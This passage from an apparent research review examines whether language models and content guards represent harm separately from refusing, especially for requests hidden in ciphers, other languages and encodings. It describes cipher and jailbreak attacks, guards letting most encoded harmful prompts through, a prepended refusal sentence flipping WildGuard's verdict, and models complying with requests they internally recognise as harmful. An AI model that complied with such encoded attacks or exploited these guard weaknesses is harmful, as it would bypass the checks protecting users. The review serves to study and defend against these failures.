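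Ciphers pose another problem for this method, because the copy that writes the description may be able to decode them itself. If the state contained only the letters "cynagf", the description might still include "plants". The logit lens can't add a decoding step like this. One check is to edit the description, rebuild the state from it and insert that state into the original model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude Opus 4.6 planning a rhyme, the model's next line changed to match about half the time. With a cipher, changing "plants" to "horses" should change the reply only if the model was using the decoded content.

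## When a model can read a request, does it represent the harm separately from refusing?

A binding failure, in which a model represents harm but doesn't refuse, is hard to demonstrate with ciphers because the model may not have read the request. Several studies avoid this problem by using text that models can certainly read. They find that information about harm is separate from the tendency to refuse inside a model, and can be present without it. A binding failure under a cipher is therefore possible, but these studies don't show that one occurs.

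### Harm at the end of the instruction, refusal just after it

The clearest evidence of a separation comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Chat software adds a few tokens after a user's message, such as the one that marks the end of the user's turn in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused significantly fewer harmful instructions when these tokens were missing. The tokens add nothing to the request, and the last token of the instruction already has access to everything the user wrote, so refusal seemed to take shape after the model had read the instruction. The researchers therefore compared models' internal states at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt.

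Models usually refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so a difference between their states in these two cases could reflect either harm or refusal. The researchers used these ordinary cases only to define two clusters of states. They then looked at where harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused fell relative to those clusters.

| Instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
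|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused it | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The exceptions were harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Their internal states tended to group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but by what the model went on to do at the end of the prompt. The later grouping is unsurprising, because the state just before the reply has to contain whatever makes the model accept or refuse. The earlier grouping is more informative, because it shows that a harmful instruction the model was about to accept still had a state similar to those of the harmful instructions it refused.

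Subtracting one cluster's average from the other's gives a direction, as in Frank's detection score. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. This rules out the possibility that a single direction represents both. But almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular, so the low cosine can't show that either direction represents what it is named after.

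### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Zhao and colleagues tested what the directions do by adding them to the models' states, a technique called *steering*. Adding either one made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions. This result doesn't distinguish the directions, so the researchers designed a task in which the two should have opposite effects. After each instruction, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

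The model normally answers "No" for an instruction about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it as "No". For a harmful instruction, the model normally answers "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No".

The harmfulness direction therefore makes a model decline to help with a cake in one setting and agree that the cake could cause harm in another. Information that the request is harmful would have both effects, while a push towards particular words probably would not. This evidence comes close to meeting Harding's criterion of use.

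The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues concluded that it produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm, because the answer about the cake stayed "No". But the refusal direction also makes the word "No" more likely. When they added it to a harmful instruction, the answer changed from the correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction may have overridden an intact judgement, or it may have changed the judgement itself. In an online discussion, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues agreed that they had counted "No" answers as refusals, and said that the direction might simply elicit words of refusal.

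### Recognising harm and answering anyway

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained strong. These jailbreaks appear to act on refusal alone. *HARC* (2026) reports that some kinds of attack suppress the refusal direction and others the harmfulness direction, in both cases before the model writes anything. If a binding failure explains Frank's results, a harmful request in cipher should score high on harmfulness and low on refusal, whereas if formal processing explains them, it should score low on both.

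Further training can also separate representing harm from refusing. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the internal difference between harmful and harmless instructions barely changed. They used that difference to build a monitor, which classifies a request by whether the model's internal state at the end of the instruction is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. The monitor correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

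The harm representation may survive partly because models start to develop it before they learn to refuse. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory blog post, extracted harmfulness directions from versions of a model saved during training. Directions from late in pretraining, before the model was trained as an assistant, had a modest effect when added to the finished assistant, and those from later training stages worked much better. Safety training may therefore work partly by connecting existing information about harm to a new behaviour.

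### A link that breaks when a model skips layers

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) counts cases in which a model recognised harm but did not refuse. It studies models that skip layers for some tokens to save computation. Li and Harris trained a linear probe at each layer on the state at the last token of the prompt. At layer 16, the probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 94.6% of the time. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the layer 20 probe detected danger but the model still gave a harmful answer.

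That count doesn't show how often ordinary chat models answer requests they have recognised as harmful. The model appears to have been FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that can skip layers from layer 17 onwards. On one set of jailbreak prompts, FlexiDepth gave harmful answers 41.67% of the time, compared with 8.33% for the standard Llama. If so, the model could recognise harm before it skipped any layers, but lost some of the later computation that turns recognition into refusal.

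Li and Harris supported this explanation by running or skipping a single later layer. In one example, the model refused to write a fake news report when layer 21 ran, but wrote one when it skipped that layer. The probe had already identified the request as harmful at layer 16. Such reversals were rare. Skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and running one missing layer turned a single harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals didn't change.

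Refusal in FlexiDepth, which skips some layers, depended mainly on computation that finished before the reply began. Running all the layers while the model processed the prompt cut harmful answers on the jailbreak set from 41.67% to 9.6%. Running them all only while it wrote the answer cut them to 36.4%. If the same is true for ciphers, a model that decodes a request only as it writes the reply may recover the content after the stage that matters most for refusal.

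### Questions that have no answer

Recognition can also fail to affect behaviour when harm isn't involved. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied impossible questions, such as one asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Models often answer such questions anyway. In models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated impossible maths and programming questions from answerable ones before the model began to reply. Steering along this direction made models more or less likely to acknowledge the problem, depending on the sign and strength of the steering, but random directions did not have this effect.

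The direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests. Du and Hu conclude that the models have a usable signal that no answer exists, but that the refusal mechanism isn't set up to use it. They call this a routing failure, which is close to what we mean by a binding failure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, report a similar mismatch in models that reason in writing, which could recognise the flaw in an unanswerable question but still failed to decline it.

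The steering results are better evidence for a routing failure than the angle between the directions is. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions are also nearly perpendicular, yet the model refuses many harmful requests. Training can teach the layers between recognition and output to connect two perpendicular directions. Safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, but it may include few of declining impossible sums. If it also includes few harmful requests in cipher, a model might recognise that such a request is harmful without having learned to refuse it.

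### One harm direction for several languages

Other languages are a closer comparison to ciphers, because they change the written form of a request but keep its meaning. Models often refuse less reliably in languages other than English. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for the cause in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the main Indian languages. They used 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmless counterpart, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

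A probe identified a prompt's language 99.6% of the time at the layer after the initial one, 40% at layer 11 of 18, and 96% at the last layer. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The middle layers therefore carry much less information about the prompt's language, and the harm directions for the different languages were most alike there. At layer 11, the cosine between the English direction and those for the Indian languages averaged 0.90, and the cosine between pairs of Indian languages averaged 0.95. In every language, the harm direction at this layer was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

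Kompella and Mahajan then added the harm direction at layer 10 as Sarvam generated each token. This turned 65% of harmful answers in the Indian languages into refusals, but made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful answers. Sarvam could evidently use the harm direction to refuse.

Adding the direction in only one pass raised the probability of refusal words, but the increase disappeared before the output. Refusal in Sarvam seems to build up as the model writes, whereas Frank describes a gate that acts within a single pass. A late signal could therefore still lead to refusal if it persisted from one token to the next. But Sarvam writes out its reasoning before answering, and Kompella and Mahajan did not test whether models that don't do this behave the same way.

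Adding the direction also had more effect at an earlier layer. At layer 8 it turned 93% of harmful answers into refusals, compared with only 29% at layer 14. This is consistent with harm having less influence when the model recognises it late in a forward pass. However, internal states tend to grow larger in later layers, so some of the decline may have come from adding the same amount to a larger state.

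Kompella and Mahajan probably go too far in concluding that the safety gap between languages isn't a failure to detect harm. Weaker detection may account for some of the gap. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts was about one and a half times as large in English as in the Indian languages, and a harm probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Their clearest figures for uneven refusal also come from another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

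### Why another study finds harm tied to language

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They examined eight languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the features they associated with harm pointed in similar directions to features for the prompt's language, but this overlap was weak in Gemma.

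The overlap affected the models' output. Removing the five strongest harm features for Hindi reduced harmful answers in all three models, but Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their output in Hindi. Gemma mostly kept writing in Hindi.

The two studies measured different things. Upadhyaya and Sikdar selected features that predict whether the model's *response* will be harmful, using only potentially harmful or unethical prompts. A feature could therefore be selected without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Such a feature may be closer to Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction, which tracks what the model is about to do, than to their harmfulness direction.

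The two studies also measured different depths. Kompella and Mahajan found the common harm direction in the middle layers, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar found the strongest ties to language in the late layers of Llama and Qwen. Sarvam, which divides some of its computation among specialised components called experts, shows both patterns. The overlap between the experts most associated with harm in English and those most associated with it in the Indian languages fell from 0.43 at layer 11 to 0.03 at the last layer (1 means the same experts). A model could represent harm in a form that several languages share, then use more language-specific computation to produce a refusal.

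### How far a cipher resembles a foreign language

In some ways, a cipher resembles a language the model knows poorly. Gross and colleagues found that Llama represented ciphers much as it did rare languages, and safety training is likely to include few examples of either. If, by its middle layers, a model could decode a cipher into the states it uses for English, the harm direction might work for the cipher as it does for Hindi.

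But Sarvam's developers built it to handle Hindi, and its training linked Hindi words with their meanings across many contexts. A model that was never trained on a particular scrambled alphabet has no such links for "cynagf" or any other encoded word. It has to work out the letters before it can use what it has learned about plants. A cosine of 0.90 between languages that a model reads well is therefore weak evidence about a cipher it can barely read.

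Letter-substitution ciphers also have an advantage over foreign languages because they preserve English grammar, word order and spelling patterns. A model that recovers the letters can therefore use what it knows about English, whereas replacing letters is not enough to recover an unknown language. ROT13 probably falls between the two cases, because models may know some common encoded words, such as "gur" ("the"), directly from their training text and have to decode the others.

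### Telling intent from words

Even in plain English, a model may represent the words in a request without representing what the user wants. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, separated the two using harmless messages in which someone shares something they made. Some senders wanted recognition and others wanted criticism, but both kinds of message ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the earlier text indicated what the sender wanted.

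Kwon wrote eight versions of the opening for each intent, trained a probe on messages with seven of them, and tested it on messages with the eighth, so the probe couldn't succeed by relying on the exact phrasing. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a message but not their order, scored 0.48 on the same task, about the same as guessing. The probe on Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. The gradual rise suggests that the model computed the intent from the message. When Kwon deliberately let the wording give away the answer, the probe scored 1.00 even at layer 6.

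The probe might still have detected an instruction instead of an intent, because messages asking for criticism contained commands such as "be blunt", while those seeking recognition made no request. Kwon therefore tested another set in which every message made an explicit request, either to celebrate the work or to criticise it. The probe's accuracy remained between about 0.90 and 1.00 in four models, compared with 0.69 for the bag of words. In a further set, the sender never stated a preference, but a birthday present for a parent implied a wish for recognition and a work portfolio implied a wish for criticism. Probes on six models scored between 0.87 and 0.95, and the bag of words scored 0.65.

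These controls make it likely that the models represented what the sender wanted, but the models didn't always act on it. Qwen2.5-3B offered unwanted feedback in 35% of its replies to people who wanted recognition. Steering the model along a direction for the intent reduced this to 2%. Three of the six models had a clear gap between representing the intent and acting on it, while the other three usually responded appropriately without steering.

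Kwon's results also suggest caution about the claim that information arrives too late. In Qwen2.5-3B, the intent was fully readable at layer 24. Steering had almost no effect at that layer but worked at layer 28. Kwon points out that the same delay is common for information that models do act on, so the delay alone doesn't show that the model failed to pass the intent on to its output. To interpret a delay under a cipher, researchers would need to know how many layers the same model takes to turn recognition into refusal in plain text.

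The intents Kwon studied did not include harmful intent, but the experiment sets a standard for harm probes, which need to work on new wording and outperform a classifier that sees only the words. A cipher doesn't make it easier to outperform that classifier, because a bag-of-words classifier can learn enciphered spellings too.

### Monitoring models that have learned a cipher

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) applied probes to models that could read ciphers. Companies that sell access to language models often let customers train them further. A customer could teach a model a cipher and then exchange harmful messages with it that the company's filters can't read. The researchers trained several versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, some on ciphers and others on ordinary tasks such as answering questions about proteins. They then trained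 a single linear probe on layer 32 across these versions to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The probe caught every harmful prompt in the four ciphers from its training data. It also did well on three it had not seen:

| Cipher not used to train the probe | Harmful prompts detected |
|---|---|
| Another scrambled alphabet, similar to two used in training | 96.8% |
| A scheme that hides messages in verse, similar to one used in training | 99.3% |
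| A substitution cipher based on a grid of letters | 99.5% |

The probe was at least 99.6% accurate on the harmless prompts from the ordinary models. Youstra and colleagues conclude that the probe learned representations of harm that don't depend on the cipher. If that were right, it would be good evidence that a model can decode a request and represent its harmfulness.

But this conclusion needs a different comparison. The harmless prompts were in plain text and came from the models trained on ordinary tasks, while the encoded prompts were all harmful and came from the models trained on ciphers. A probe that detected only whether a prompt was encoded, or whether the model had learned a cipher, could have achieved the same results. Youstra and colleagues deliberately left harmless use of the cipher-trained models out of their benchmark. This might not matter to a company that wants to block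 all encoded messages, but the results don't show how the probe would classify a harmless message such as "water the plants" in one of these ciphers.

A probe trained only on plain text had limited success with harmful prompts in unfamiliar ciphers. Adding a single family of ciphers to its training data improved it dramatically. The probe may have needed ciphertext to find a representation of harm that works across formats, or it may equally have learned that encoded prompts were always harmful.

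The plain-text probe failed on ciphered prompts, whereas Kompella and Mahajan found nearly identical harm directions across languages. The failure may mean that these models represented harm differently in cipher, or not at all. But they might also have used the same harm direction for plain text and cipher. As in Frank's experiment, encoding might lower every score, so that harmful prompts fall below the probe's threshold but still score higher than harmless prompts in the same cipher.

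Youstra and colleagues also removed the direction that the probe had used, trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process. Accuracy stayed almost perfect for about 100 rounds and was above chance until around the 300th. They take this as evidence that harm occupies many dimensions. But ciphertext differs from English in many ways, and a model trained on ciphers differs in many ways from one trained on protein questions, so a probe that detected only these differences would probably also have many directions to use.

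## Can a harm probe respond to the form of a text instead of its meaning?

A linear probe learns whatever separates the two groups of texts in its training data. If the harmful texts also tend to be longer, or to begin with "how to", the probe may learn to detect length or phrasing instead of harm. These properties are *form-level correlates* of harm. They accompany harm in a particular collection of prompts but aren't what makes a request harmful. Many survive encoding. For example, a long sentence is still long in ROT13. A probe that relies on them can therefore appear to detect harmful content in ciphertext that the model cannot decode.

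### What probes learn from ordinary collections of prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the model's last-layer state at the last token to separate harmful prompts from ordinary questions and instructions. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new prompts from the same collections, but the paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on prompts from other collections.

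Most of the errors were on harmful prompts. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on unfamiliar harmless prompts and by 56 to 99 points on unfamiliar harmful ones. One probe on Gemma 3 27B labelled every HarmBench prompt in the test as harmless. The probes had apparently learned to recognise the harmful prompts of one collection and treated most other text as harmless. However, accuracy depends on the score threshold that separates the two labels. If all the scores were lower on the new collections, harmful prompts might still have scored higher than harmless ones.

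To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues compared them with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On familiar data, the classifier was right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. So wording alone was almost enough to tell the collections apart, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it.

In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones and left the grammar unchanged, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the new prompts so that they no longer followed the pattern of an instruction, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on instruction patterns.

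The rephrasing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probes had already labelled most unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless and might have given that label to any rephrased prompt. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would have tested this. The bread test doesn't have this problem, because there the probes labelled harmless text as harmful.

The probes also responded to individual words. XSTest, a test set for unnecessary refusals, contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. The probes labelled 40% to 80% of these prompts as harmful.

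None of this shows that the models themselves lacked a harm representation. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. But the prompts came from collections in which a word counter could nearly separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, so the models may also have relied partly on wording.

### Training a probe on harder examples

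Better training data can make a probe less dependent on individual words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where the same alarming words appear in harmful and harmless prompts. Tsatsos measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on kinds of prompt that were not in their training data. The best classifier that used only the text scored 0.73.

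But on prompts from another source, the probes' advantage over that classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detected the appearance of harm.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used a harder comparison of 70 pairs of requests on the same topics and in similar wording. One request in each pair asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Probes trained on ordinary datasets had an AUC of at least 0.996 on prompts like those in their training data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the pairs. With thresholds set on the original data, they flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

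Even so, the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. The probes had detected something related to harm, but differences between topics affected the scores too much for one threshold to separate the harmful requests from their partners. Probes that Schwarz trained on the matched pairs did separate them in all three models tested, so the models' states contained information that the original probes had failed to extract.

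### When a probe detects the format

A prompt's layout can mislead a probe as easily as its wording can. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers usually train such probes on exam questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in layout. For example, the exam questions list four possible answers.

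Devbunova separated purpose from format by adding the two missing combinations: users' requests rewritten as exam questions, and conversational text from a dialogue test. The table shows how often probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled each kind of prompt as a test.

| Kind of prompt | Probe trained on the usual two kinds | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test, exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
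| Test, conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request, conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request, exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe classified texts by their format in almost every case. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the exam questions and chat messages in the probe's training data, so length didn't explain this. Rewriting users' requests in academic language without changing the layout had almost no effect on the probe's output.

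Training on all four kinds of prompt seemed to solve the problem, but this probe might have learned to recognise the four sources instead of the prompts' purpose. For example, all the conversational test prompts came from a single collection and were shorter than the others. The usual probe's failure therefore supports the claim that probes can mistake format for purpose more strongly than this probe's success supports the claim that the model represents being tested.

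Format can also be much easier to detect than harm. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), a probe on a model's attention patterns distinguished poetry from prose with 98.5% accuracy, while probes for safety were only about 66% accurate. A probe trained on encoded harmful prompts and plain harmless ones, like the one Youstra and colleagues trained, can succeed by learning only to tell encoded text from plain text.

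### Two guards and nineteen encodings

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid that mistake when they tested whether two content guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, represent the harmful requests they let through. They used JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts and their 100 harmless counterparts, each in plain text and in 19 encodings. Twelve of the encodings were ciphers or codes such as ROT13, Base64 and Morse code, two reversed the order of the letters or words, and five changed only the appearance of the text or added invisible characters.

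For each guard, the researchers trained a probe on the plain-text prompts and applied it unchanged to the encoded ones, so the probe could not learn enciphered spellings. It should succeed on ciphertext only if the guard's states for English and ciphertext have something in common.

They read the guard's verdict from the same forward pass, which gave four possible outcomes for each harmful prompt:

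| | Guard blocks the prompt | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects harm | Blocked on content | Decoded but not blocked |
| Probe does not detect harm | Blocked without decoding | Never decoded |

This table is useful only if the probe's readings reflect decoded content. The usual check is to shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times and see whether the probe matches the real labels better than the shuffled ones. The probe passed this check for 17 of the 19 encodings in Llama Guard and 12 in WildGuard, but most of these results failed further controls.

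A harm probe can respond to the length of a text instead of its meaning. Suppose we test a probe for gardening on ROT13 text, and the gardening sentences are longer than the others. A probe that detects only length would score "Water the tomato plants by the kitchen window" higher than "paint the wall" even if the model decoded neither. Ordinary shuffling of the labels breaks the link between gardening and length, so this probe would still do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones and pass the test. Zhang and colleagues shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, so that such a probe would do equally well on both. This mattered because their harmful prompts averaged 86.0 characters and their harmless ones 73.8, and length alone gave an AUC of 0.654.

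**A floor.** Other surface properties, such as the number of words, can also survive encoding. To estimate their effect, a researcher can apply the probe to text that the model cannot decode. If the gardening probe scores 0.68 on an unreadable cipher, then 0.69 on ROT13 is no evidence that the model has decoded the ROT13. Zhang and colleagues could not ask the guards to decode anything, because guards only return verdicts, so they tested the general-purpose models on which the guards are based. One model could decode none of the prompts in 12 of the encodings, and the other none in 14. The researchers set the floor for each guard from the probe's AUC on these encodings:

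floor = mean + 2 × standard deviation

Suppose a probe is trained on "water the plants" and tested on the same sentence in look-alike letters. If the model represents both versions similarly, the probe can repeat the label it learned for that sentence, whatever the label means. Probes memorise labels easily, and Frank notes that those trained on shuffled labels can reach 100% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the probe on half the plain-text prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits.

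The next table shows how many encodings passed as the researchers added each control. The numbers in brackets show how many of these the base model could not decode at all, which means those encodings probably passed by mistake.

| Controls applied | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 17 (at least 10) | 12 (at least 7) |
| Shuffling among similar lengths | 6 (1) | 7 (3) |
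| Floor added | 4 (0) | 4 (0) |
| Held-out prompts added | 3 (0) | 4 (0) |

Matching for length removed most of the probable mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found none after they added the floor, but this is not independent evidence that the floor works, because they built it from the same undecodable encodings that they count as mistakes.

### The Caesar cipher result

Llama Guard's base model could not decode a single prompt in one Caesar cipher. Yet before the floor was added, the probe's results implied that Llama Guard had decoded 77% of the harmful prompts in that cipher. Llama Guard blocked none of them, so it appeared to have a serious policy failure, representing the harm in most of the prompts but letting them all through. The probe's AUC was only a few thousandths above its range on the other unreadable encodings, and the result had passed the length test, so the probe was probably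 detecting a surface property other than length. WildGuard produced three similar results, of 76%, 69% and 66%, also on encodings that its base model could not decode.

These errors look like policy failures because of how the "decoded but not blocked" figure works. It is roughly

decoded but not blocked ≈ share the probe labels decoded × (1 − share the guard blocks)

If a guard blocks nothing, the second factor is 1, and every probe error counts as a policy failure. If the guard blocks 90% of prompts, most of those errors count as "blocked on content" instead. A faulty probe therefore inflates the policy failure rate most on the encodings that the guard is least likely to have decoded.

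Llama Guard might have represented content that the base model failed to decode, since training as a guard might have made it better at decoding. If the guards did represent content in some of the supposedly unreadable encodings, the floor would be too high, and the researchers would have discarded some real results. That would make their remaining findings more conservative. The 77% figure is therefore best treated as unsupported rather than disproven.

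### How the probe recognised prompts it had already seen

Look-alike letters produced the highest AUC in the study, 0.985 in Llama Guard, but it fell to 0.845 on held-out prompts. The higher score already looked suspect because a probe tested on new prompts in plain English scored only 0.935, and it would be strange for harm to be easier to detect in disguised text than in English. It is more plausible that the probe did better because it had seen the prompts before.

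Part of the fall might have come from training the probes on half as many prompts. To check this, Zhang and colleagues also tested these probes on encoded versions of their training prompts. For the two guards, having trained on a prompt raised AUC by between 0.147 and 0.238 on look-alike letters, invisible characters and similar encodings. On encodings that the base models could not read, it raised AUC by at most 0.048.

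The floor could not have revealed this problem because it came from encodings the guard cannot read. A probe can recognise an encoded prompt only if the guard's states for the encoded and English versions are similar, which is unlikely for those encodings. This kind of memory therefore barely affected the floor, but the researchers applied the floor to readable encodings, where the effect was greatest. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* warns that the same problem affects any probe trained on plain prompts and tested on encoded versions of them, which is the usual design.

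If a guard model represents "water the plants" similarly in ordinary and look-alike letters, it has recovered something about that sentence from the disguised version. But it may have recovered only the words, so the similarity doesn't show that the model represents whether the request is harmful.

The held-out test removed one encoding, full-width letters in Llama Guard, where the AUC of 0.706 was below the minimum of 0.707. That difference is too small to mean much, because the AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across splits.

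### What was left

As another control on the guards' verdicts, Zhang and colleagues put the wrapper that announces an encoding around harmless plain English. When the wrapper named combining marks, which are accents added to letters, WildGuard blocked 44% of these harmless prompts but only 25% of the harmful prompts that actually used the marks. Because of this difference, the researchers withdrew their largest remaining result, that WildGuard seemed to decode 56% of those harmful prompts without blocking them.

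Three encodings then remained for each guard. The last two columns show harmful prompts that the guard represented but did not block. The first of these columns uses a probe that had seen all the prompts in plain text, and the second uses held-out prompts.

| Guard | Encoding | Blocked, per 100 | Represented but not blocked: prompts seen | Represented but not blocked: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
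| Llama Guard 3 | Look-alike letters | 92 | 7 | 3.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Invisible characters | 83 | 17 | 8.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Reversed word order | 65 | 8 | 5.0 |
| WildGuard | Look-alike letters | 75 | 23 | 4.1 |
| WildGuard | Invisible characters | 71 | 23 | 6.8 |
| WildGuard | Reversed word order | 73 | 9 | 2.7 |

Only the results for invisible characters stayed above zero in almost all the random splits, ranging from 2 to 16 prompts per 100 for Llama Guard and from 2 to 14 for WildGuard. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim a policy failure only for this encoding, in about 8 of every 100 harmful prompts for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard. This encoding is very different from a cipher because it leaves every letter of the message in place and only inserts invisible characters between the letters.

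The similar counts are some evidence of a policy failure in Llama Guard but very little in WildGuard. A prompt counts as decoded if it scores higher than 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding, so a quarter of the harmless prompts also count as decoded. WildGuard let through 29 of 100 harmful prompts with invisible characters, and seven of those were reported as decoded. If the probe could not tell the 29 from harmless prompts, about seven would still count as decoded. Llama Guard let through 17, of which eight were reported as decoded, while the same rough calculation gives about four.

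The researchers describe the counts as lower bounds because a probe is more likely to miss the content of a prompt it hasn't seen. This concern is reasonable, but the probe's false alarms push the counts up. The study also measured only whether information about harm was present in a guard's state, not whether the guard could use it.

### Unmeasured is different from undecoded

The surviving results all come from encodings that leave the letters or words easy to recover. Zhang and colleagues could not trust the probe's readings for the ciphers, so they call these cases *unmeasured*. The guards blocked at most 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any cipher, but without a reliable probe reading, this does not establish that they failed to decode the rest.

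For example, suppose a guard receives "jngre gur cynagf" and the gardening probe's score is no higher than the floor. The guard may have decoded nothing, or it may represent watering plants at a token position the researchers did not examine. The information may also be spread over several tokens, or have a form that a linear probe cannot read. Labelling the prompt "never decoded" would assume the first explanation without evidence.

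A guard that lets through almost every ROT13 attack clearly needs to change, but the study cannot show a developer which remedy it needs.

### Do guards react to encoding itself?

A guard might block encoded text because it looks suspicious, without decoding it. Such prompts should appear as "blocked without decoding". Zhang and colleagues found at most 1 in 100 prompts in this category for each of the six surviving combinations of guard and encoding. Only two of all 38 combinations exceeded that rate, both in Llama Guard, with 8 in 100 for combining marks and 5 in 100 for full-width letters. Neither of these two had a reliable probe reading.

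However, these low counts of undecoded prompts come from a probe trained on the same prompts, with a threshold so lenient that it classified half the harmless prompts as decoded. The count rose from at most 4 in 100 to between 7 and 26 with held-out prompts and a stricter threshold. No test combined held-out prompts with the lenient threshold. A probe will miss some decoded content in prompts it was not trained on, so the true count probably lies between the original and higher figures.

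The block rates are better evidence because they don't depend on a probe. The two guards let almost all ciphers through, so they are unlikely to be reacting to encoding in general, though they could still react to particular encodings. They also blocked harmful prompts more often than harmless ones in each surviving encoding, by a larger margin than any simple rule based on length could produce.

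A guard's verdict can still depend on form in other ways. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested guards on chatbots' replies instead of users' prompts. They added a polite refusal to the start of harmful replies. One such sentence changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the harmful replies, while three unrelated sentences together changed it for only 0.7%. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data were labelled "harmless", so the guard had probably learned to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. Because the rest of each reply was unchanged, this experiment shows directly that form affected the verdict.

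### A probe that improved when the model learned the cipher

A harm probe can also work on real ciphers when the model has learned to read them. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect plain-text conversations that seek dangerous information, for example about biological weapons. On conversations in five ciphers, the probe's AUC was about 0.60, close to chance. After further training had taught the model the ciphers, the same probe reached up to 0.989, compared with 0.999 in plain text.

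Only the model changed in this comparison. The encoded text and the probe stayed the same, so the length or layout of the ciphertext cannot explain the improvement by itself. He and colleagues conclude that the model's states carry the meaning of the messages once it can decode them.

That conclusion holds only if the harmless conversations were also encoded. If only the harmful ones were, the probe might have responded to a distinctive representation of encoded text that the model learned from its cipher training. The result also comes from a model trained specifically on ciphers. It makes it plausible that a model can represent harm in encoded text, but it doesn't show that a model will do so when a prompt uses a new cipher.

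### What this means for the late signal in Phi

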